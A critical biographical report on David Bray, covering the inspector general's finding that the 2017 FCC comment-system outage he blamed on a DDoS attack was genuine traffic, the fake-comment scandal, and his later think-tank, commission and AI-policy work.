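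Several other things could have separated a crowd from an attack:

- how many requests each address sent
- which pages those requests were for
- whether the traffic rose and fell with the publicity

An analyst could have checked all of these in the logs. Bray's own look at the ratio, which he called a "quick analysis", might have justified telling colleagues on Monday morning that he suspected bots, but not 99.9 percent confidence or an unqualified public statement the same day.

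### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's office contacted FCC managers on May 10, 2017, two days after Bray's statement. It published its 106-page report on August 7, 2018. Investigators had expected to start with the analysis mentioned in Bray's statement and then review later analyses. They "learned very quickly" that no analysis supported the statement and that no later ones existed. Logs and other material were also not readily available.

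The investigators therefore had to reconstruct the night themselves. They found that spikes in traffic matched the timing of the broadcast and of the videos and social media posts that followed. They also interviewed a security contractor who had been in a position to evaluate the traffic and who thought most of it was "flash traffic", a sudden rush of genuine visitors, along with volume problems caused by the system's design. The investigators did not find the coordination they would expect in a DDoS attack.

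Dampier (2018) reproduces the inspector general's main conclusions in *FCC's Inspector General Finds Chairman Ajit Pai Made Up Claimed Denial of Service Attack*, an article for an advocacy site. The inspector general concluded that the slowdown was "likely" caused by a combination of Oliver's audience and high traffic resulting from faults in the system's design. The attack theory did not rest on "substantive analysis" and contradicted the opinions of the FCC's ECFS expert and Pai's chief of staff. The inspector general also found that the FCC, "relying on Bray's explanation of the events, misrepresented facts" and gave Congress misleading answers.

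The FCC's own conduct also suggested that there had been no attack. Staff had prepared none of the documents that its procedures require after a security incident, and the agency had never internally classified the event as one. Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes the inspector general's summary that the published accounts were "at best" the result of "a rush to judgment". The headline's "made up" goes further than the inspector general, who wrote that certain managers and staff had "mischaracterized" the event to Pai's office as a crime rather than a failing of the system. That leaves open whether they knew their account was wrong.

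The investigators found a small amount of anomalous activity and could not entirely rule out individual denial-of-service attempts between May 7 and May 9. They judged that any such attempts were far too small, compared with the viral traffic, to have measurably affected the system. These findings do not support Bray's statement that multiple distributed attacks caused the delays.

The investigators apparently never spoke to Bray, which is a more serious gap. Gizmodo's *FCC's Ajit Pai Blames Former CIO for Bogus 'DDoS' Attack Claims* quotes a statement a friend issued on his behalf, saying that nobody had contacted him to ask "what he had seen, observed, or concluded". He was running the People-Centered Internet coalition by then, so he should not have been hard to find. The FCC did not respond when Gizmodo asked why investigators had left him out. His absence matters little for the cause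 of the outage, which they could judge from the traffic. But it considerably weakens the account of what he knew and believed, which comes from his emails and from former colleagues who had their own conduct to explain.

The statement also said that ECFS was up more than 99.4 percent of the time over the whole comment period. That may well be true, but the system could have been down all night after Oliver's broadcast and all the next morning and still have met that figure. The period from the broadcast to mid-August, the FCC's original deadline for the last round of comments, was about 100 days, and 0.6 percent of that is more than 14 hours.

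During the inquiry, investigators became concerned that three FCC officials, whom Gizmodo does not name, might have broken the law by lying to members of Congress. The inspector general referred the matter to the Justice Department in December 2017, and the US Attorney's Office in Washington declined to prosecute. Prosecutors would have had to prove that someone knew a statement was false, so the decision is compatible with the finding that the answers misled Congress.

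### Who was responsible

In a statement the day before the report, Pai (2018) said he was "deeply disappointed" that Bray, whom he described as a hire of the previous administration, had given inaccurate information to him, Congress and the public. He also blamed a culture in which IT staff had hesitated to contradict Bray in front of management. He said the report disproved the "conspiracy theory" that his office had known the information was wrong. Ten days later he told a Senate hearing that he had suspected Oliver's show from the start but had trusted Bray, according to TheBlaze's *FCC chairman testifies before Congress about falsified cyberattack* (2018). He said he had wanted to correct the record, but by the time he learned the truth, the inspector general had begun an inquiry and asked his office not to discuss it.

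The emails support the first part of this. Pai's chief of staff asked Bray the right question within hours, and Bray answered very confidently but incorrectly. An agency can mislead Congress by repeating something it believes, so Pai's defense need not contradict the finding that the FCC misled Congress, although Dampier argues that it does.

In a letter included in the report and quoted in PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, Pai wrote that Summerlin and Christine Calvosa, the acting CIO, had also assured him that bots were to blame. He said neither had hinted at any disagreement. Yet Summerlin told investigators that he had fought Bray over the press release. Either Summerlin kept his doubts from Pai, or they were narrower than he later made them sound, perhaps about the motive rather than whether bots were responsible.

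Free Press' *FCC Inspector General Report Shows Chairman Pai's Office Misled the Public* (2018) rejects Pai's attempt to blame Bray and the previous administration. The group, which campaigns for net neutrality, notes that Bray was working for Pai in May 2017 and that Pai's own spokesman made the later claims about documentation. It accuses Pai's office of a "general willingness to ignore logic and contradictory evidence" that did not suit its agenda. Free Press opposed the repeal and is judging motive here, but its point about the spokesman is sound. By July 2017 the FCC had told a reporter in writing that it held no analysis, which gave its leaders their own reason to check Bray's account.

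Jessica Rosenworcel, the commission's Democrat, called the attack claim "bogus" in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel in Response to FCC's Inspector General Report* (2018). She said millions of Americans had overwhelmed the system because they cared about the rules. The FCC counted 2.1 million comments from May 8 to May 12, compared with a usual 10,000 a day for all its proceedings, so "millions" fits the total for that week better than the number submitted on the night of the outage.

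Bray bears most of the responsibility for the original claim. He also ran the department in charge of ECFS. His team had moved the system out of headquarters in 2015, and by 2017 it was on a commercial cloud service. He had long argued that the cloud would make the FCC more resilient, but a cloud service adds capacity in time only if the customer has arranged for it. The FCC told Congress in July 2017 that it had since set up a better way to predict surges and get extra capacity quickly. The IT department had had three years to do that after the 2014 crash, and media relations could have told it when to expect the 2017 surge.

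### The fake comments

The outage is easy to confuse with a separate scandal over fake comments in the same proceeding. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments filed were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* reports that a coalition of broadband companies and trade groups paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of the fake comments. The contractors it hired used real people's names without their consent, though James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names in support of the rules. Another 1.6 million fake comments in support came from a source investigators could not identify.

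Automated software played a large part in the proceeding, and Bray was right to worry about it in general. But James's finding concerns who filed the comments, not why ECFS slowed down on May 7 and 8. ECFS had received about 90,000 comments on May 8 by midday, less than half a percent of the eventual total, and Bray had said in his public statement that the attackers were not filing comments.

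## People-Centered Internet, the Atlantic Council and Stimson, 2017–2026

On June 5, 2017, four weeks after the comment system failed, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced that Bray would lead its new Office of Ventures and Innovation. The agency makes maps and analyzes satellite imagery for the military and the intelligence services. His job would have covered partnering with companies and adopting machine learning, according to Federal News Network (2017).

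Bray never started at the intelligence agency. On August 17 he told colleagues that he would leave government to run the People-Centered Internet, a coalition chaired by Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Bray was already a senior fellow there. Nextgov/FCW's *David Bray leaving government for community internet coalition* reports that the opportunity came from a conversation with Cerf at a conference in June, while family leave was delaying Bray's start at the agency. He also planned to consult privately on machine learning and data integration.

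Sources differ on when he left the FCC. The intelligence agency prematurely called him the "former" CIO on June 5. He went on leave later that month, and Christine Calvosa became acting CIO. In August he told staff that he would finish his leave and exit paperwork before the end of September, so he remained an FCC employee until about then, perhaps slightly longer. Calvosa was running the office when Pai credited the CIO with the July answers to House Democrats, so some or all of those answers may have been hers.

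### The People-Centered Internet

Cerf founded the coalition with Mei Lin Fung, a technologist. They wanted to find and give awards to local projects that used the internet to measurably improve people's lives, and to help other communities copy what worked. People-Centered Internet's *Dr. David Bray Joining the People Centered Internet as Executive Director* (2017) lists the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Internet Society among the coalition's allies.

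Bray ran the coalition until the start of 2020, but there is no good evidence that it completed any project under him. The announcement predates his first day, and the Atlantic Council's profile of him describes the coalition's purpose but names no project, community or result. Fung described a group of "mobilized volunteers". Such a group may mostly introduce people to one another, which leaves little trace, but the coalition promised measurable improvements and should have been able to point to one.

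According to the same profile, in 2018 he also advised the Navy and Marines on adaptability and US Special Operations Command on countering false information online. *Dr. David Bray*, a 2022 biography from the defense industry association NDIA, mentions him "personally surviving a disinformation attack that occurred in 2018". It does not identify the attack or indicate whether it was related to the inspector general's report on the FCC outage, published in August 2018.

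### The GeoTech Center

In December 2019 Bray agreed to set up a technology center at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. The GeoTech Center opened in 2020 to promote uses of technology and data that benefit people and keep the peace. It began working on COVID-19 immediately.

In an article that April, Bray and Robert Cohen suggested that broken supply chains in Asia might lead Western manufacturers to use more AI in factories at home. Three days later, Bray moderated a panel on standards for a safe return to work. The Atlantic Council's list of his work is mostly events and short commentaries like these. They may have helped people making decisions under pressure, but it is hard to find a decision they changed.

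### The GeoTech Commission

The center's largest project was the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data, which Bray directed. After 14 months of work, the commission published its findings in May 2021 in the Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies*.

John Goodman, chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, and Teresa Carlson, president of the software company Splunk, co-chaired the commission. The 14 other commissioners included Cerf, former Homeland Security secretary Michael Chertoff, and Susan Gordon, formerly the second-ranking official in national intelligence. Accenture Federal Services and Amazon Web Services paid for the project, as the Atlantic Council (2021) disclosed at the launch. Besides Goodman, commissioners with ties to the sponsors included an Amazon Web Services vice president and Accenture's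 chief technology officer.

The commission made 38 numbered recommendations in six areas: scientific leadership, secure communications, trust in the digital economy, supply chains, health, and space. A seventh chapter dealt with the future of work. The main proposals on data, AI and supply chains were:

- **A national privacy standard.** Companies would need people's express consent to collect personal data, and people could later withdraw it, have the data destroyed or move it elsewhere. Independent auditors would check companies every year. The standard would override inconsistent state laws.
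- **An auditor of digital trust.** Congress would give GAO or an independent body the job of checking whether protections for users work.
- **AI trials in public services.** Congress would pay for local, state and federal projects in areas such as health care and job training. The projects were to improve access and to support human workers rather than replace them.
- **A framework for judging uses of AI.** The National Academy of Sciences would set out the ethical and governance questions for specific uses and identify where new federal rules were needed.
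- **Wider oversight of supply chains.** The government would work out which goods and software the country could not do without, then test those supply chains regularly with allies. The commission also wanted investment in a secure supply of computer chips.

Both sponsors sell technology to governments and would be natural bidders for the AI trials, so they had an obvious interest in some of these proposals. Others would have burdened them, as annual privacy audits do any company that holds a lot of personal data. However, large companies often accept one national rule if it replaces fifty state ones.

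More than four years later, Congress had still not passed the privacy standard. Neil Richards, a law professor who supports a federal privacy law, testified in September 2025 that the United States was the only advanced economy without one, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

The chip recommendation did better, as the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided more than $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. But Congress had already authorized the subsidies in a defense law that took effect in January 2021, four months before the commission reported. In the same law, Congress ordered the voluntary AI framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. The commission had proposed that a different body create the framework.

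The commission was right about where policy was heading, but there is little sign that it influenced policy. In some cases, the commission drew on existing proposals. Its privacy chapter uses as an example a bill by Representative Suzan DelBene, one of the commission's honorary co-chairs, that already included consent, independent audits and an override of state law.

The honorary co-chairs are also the basis for references to bipartisan backing in Bray's profiles. OECD.AI's profile, for instance, refers to a "successful bipartisan Commission" that "included" two senators and two representatives. They were Democrats Mark Warner and DelBene and Republicans Rob Portman and Michael McCaul. The report lists them separately from the commissioners. At the launch, Carlson spoke of "bi-partisan buy-in from U.S. Congress", and Bray said the work represented a consensus of public and private leaders.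 The launch announcement quotes Bray, the co-chairs and the Amazon executive, but none of the four legislators.

Four members of Congress from both parties lent their names to the project, which shows that they thought it respectable but not that they agreed with all 38 recommendations. Congress as a body did not endorse the project or its recommendations. The Cipher Brief's profile credits Bray with running "two National Commissions". One is the earlier commission on intelligence research. If the other is the GeoTech Commission, the label is misleading, because a think tank created it with corporate money.

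### Stimson and his current posts

In 2021 Bray became a distinguished fellow at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, which focuses on international security. A distinguished fellow is usually a senior outside expert who writes and speaks under an institution's name while earning a living elsewhere. Bray advises organizations and startups through his own business, LeadDoAdapt Ventures. His profiles describe many of these ventures as "under the radar" without naming them, so outsiders cannot judge his work with them.

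Bray became co-chair of Stimson's Alfred Lee Loomis Innovation Council in 2022 and later chair of its accelerator. He told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. David Bray* (2025) that the council brings industry leaders together to adapt projects to developments in AI. Its members also discuss cybersecurity and climate resilience.

Companies can pay to support the council as "Envoys". According to Stimson Center's *Loomis Envoys*, these sponsors are offered an event about their own company, where council members give advice without being quoted by name. Think tanks often raise money this way, and private advice can be franker. But the privacy also means outsiders cannot tell what the council told a sponsor, or whether the sponsor's interests affected the council's public work. It is also unclear what the accelerator has produced.

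His most developed piece for Stimson is a February 2025 policy memo on export controls, part of a series the center publishes with *The National Interest*. Bray argues that officials write technology controls without asking how adversaries will exploit them. He wants a permanent "red team", a group that attacks plans before they take effect. AI would generate many possible responses by adversaries, and human experts would look for what the AI had missed. Every new technology policy would have to go through this review before it could go ahead.

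Bray gives three examples of controls that backfired. The best is China, which restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022. Iran built networks of front companies to get around controls and then, he writes, let other countries use them. The Russian example is weaker. He says Russia used strict American rules to market its RD-180 rocket engine to other countries, but the source he links to is about the engine's use on the Atlas V, an American rocket.

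Anticipating retaliation is useful, but it does not show whether a control is worth having. Officials may have expected China to respond and gone ahead anyway. The memo also describes no trial in which a team of people and AI caught something ordinary reviewers had missed. It would be sensible to establish that such teams can do this before making the review compulsory.

Bray's profiles fall out of date at different rates. Data.org's profile still has him as the Loomis Council's co-chair, for example. The most recent is the 2026 profile from George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a visiting fellow. The latest evidence for each post is as follows:

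| Organization | Role | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson Center | Distinguished fellow; chair of the Loomis accelerator | National Security Institute, 2026 |
| German Marshall Fund | Distinguished fellow | National Security Institute, 2026 |
| LeadDoAdapt Ventures | Principal and chief executive | National Security Institute, 2026 |
| National Security Institute | Visiting fellow | National Security Institute, July 2026 |
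| General Catalyst Institute | Senior adviser | Bray, September 2025 |
| Atlantic Council | Former distinguished fellow | Atlantic Council, undated |

This report's only source for the German Marshall Fund post is the 2026 profile. The profile omits a fellowship with Business Executives for National Security that the National Academy of Public Administration lists, so the fellowship may have ended.

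### His positions on data and AI

Bray gave his fullest recent account of his views in September 2025, at a House subcommittee hearing on whether Congress should override state AI laws. He thinks people should decide when an AI system uses their data. He saw much promise in federated learning, which trains a model on data where it is already stored instead of copying it to a central server. He told Representative Ben Cline that a musician could let a company train on recordings this way in return for payment, with a record of each transaction. He reasoned that control over access gives the owner bargaining power.

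Federated learning changes where training happens but does not make a company ask permission. A company that already has a copy of the data can use it, so the owner's bargaining power has to come from law. Bray suggested updating the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies, and HIPAA, the health privacy law, which applies mainly to health care providers and insurers. Neither covers most companies that train AI. The privacy standard his own commission had proposed would have fitted his argument better. He attached the commission's report to his testimony but did not repeat the proposal.

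He made a similar argument about connected devices, such as sensors and cameras, in a July 2020 discussion summarized by the Atlantic Council. He argued that they produce so much data about individuals that society needs new systems to manage and account for it, and that the aim should be transparency and participation rather than a surveillance state. But knowing that a device is recording doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. For example, a neighbor walking past a doorbell camera can't change its settings as the owner can.

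In *Democratization of Danger*, Bray and Jonas apply the same concern to security. Small groups can now use drones or gene-editing tools to do harm that once required a state's resources, and they fear that governments will respond with central surveillance at the expense of liberty. That fear is reasonable, but engineered disease is a hard case because waiting for the first victims could lead to many deaths, so some monitoring in advance may be the lesser evil. Bray may partly agree, since he titled a June 2026 article "Biological Smoke Detectors" and argued in its subtitle against "censoring AI capabilities".

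For government work, Bray's main example is a Veterans Affairs form that AI can turn into a conversation. He says this greatly shortens the time it takes to complete the form and gets veterans into care sooner, though he gave the subcommittee no figures. In the same testimony, he warned that generative AI, the kind that holds conversations, gives less predictable results than older methods. A veteran whose answer the system records wrongly could lose a benefit without knowing why. The proposal needs a way to catch such errors, but Bray did not describe one.

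His latest articles are largely about trust. In July 2026 he co-wrote "Why trust, not technology, will decide who wins the agentic AI era", according to the National Security Institute. Agentic AI carries out tasks on a person's behalf. The GeoTech Commission had said in 2021 that people's distrust of digital services holds back economic growth.

It is less clear how companies should earn that trust. Bray told Congress that upgrading existing laws field by field was more practical than "new, sweeping AI regulations", because the risks depend on the use. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, agreed with him. Richards, who was on the same panel, also wanted trust but drew a different lesson from the internet's history, arguing that new state laws on privacy and data security made people willing to give Amazon their credit card numbers. If he is right, light regulation could undermine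 the trust that Bray wants.

Amending existing laws also works less well for problems that no established field of law clearly covers, such as a chatbot that forms an emotional bond with a child. Several parents at the hearing had lost children after such conversations or other harm online. Bray agreed with the chairman, Darrell Issa, that anyone harmed must be able to sue, under state law if no federal law allows it. His prepared testimony took no position on whether to override state AI laws, the main question of the hearing.

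### Fellowships and honors

Bray's general honors vary considerably in selectivity and in what they recognize. Two are competitive fellowships awarded for promise as much as achievement. The Eisenhower Fellowships, run by a Philadelphia nonprofit, send mid-career professionals abroad for several weeks to meet people in their field. Bray went to Taiwan and Australia in 2015 to discuss cybersecurity for connected devices. The German Marshall Fund's Marshall Memorial Fellowship, a similar program for rising leaders from the United States and Europe, took him to Europe in 2018.

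Bray was a World Economic Forum Young Global Leader from 2016 to 2021. The Forum chooses members of the program from nominees under 40 and gives them several years of meetings and training. Business Insider put him on its 2016 list of 24 Americans under 40 "Who Are Changing the World". Nearly every profile of him repeats this, but it is the weakest evidence among these honors because it was a news site's editorial choice.

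Bray's most significant honor is probably his 2023 election to the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress chartered to advise governments on how to run themselves. Its existing fellows, who know the field, elected him five years after the inspector general's findings became public. The academy later named him one of 250 "Public Service Champions" for the country's 250th anniversary, and Emory's graduate school gave him its distinguished alumni award in 2025. The Marconi Society, which honors work in communications technology, chose him as the first recipient of its Excellence in AI award, which he is due to receive in November 2026.
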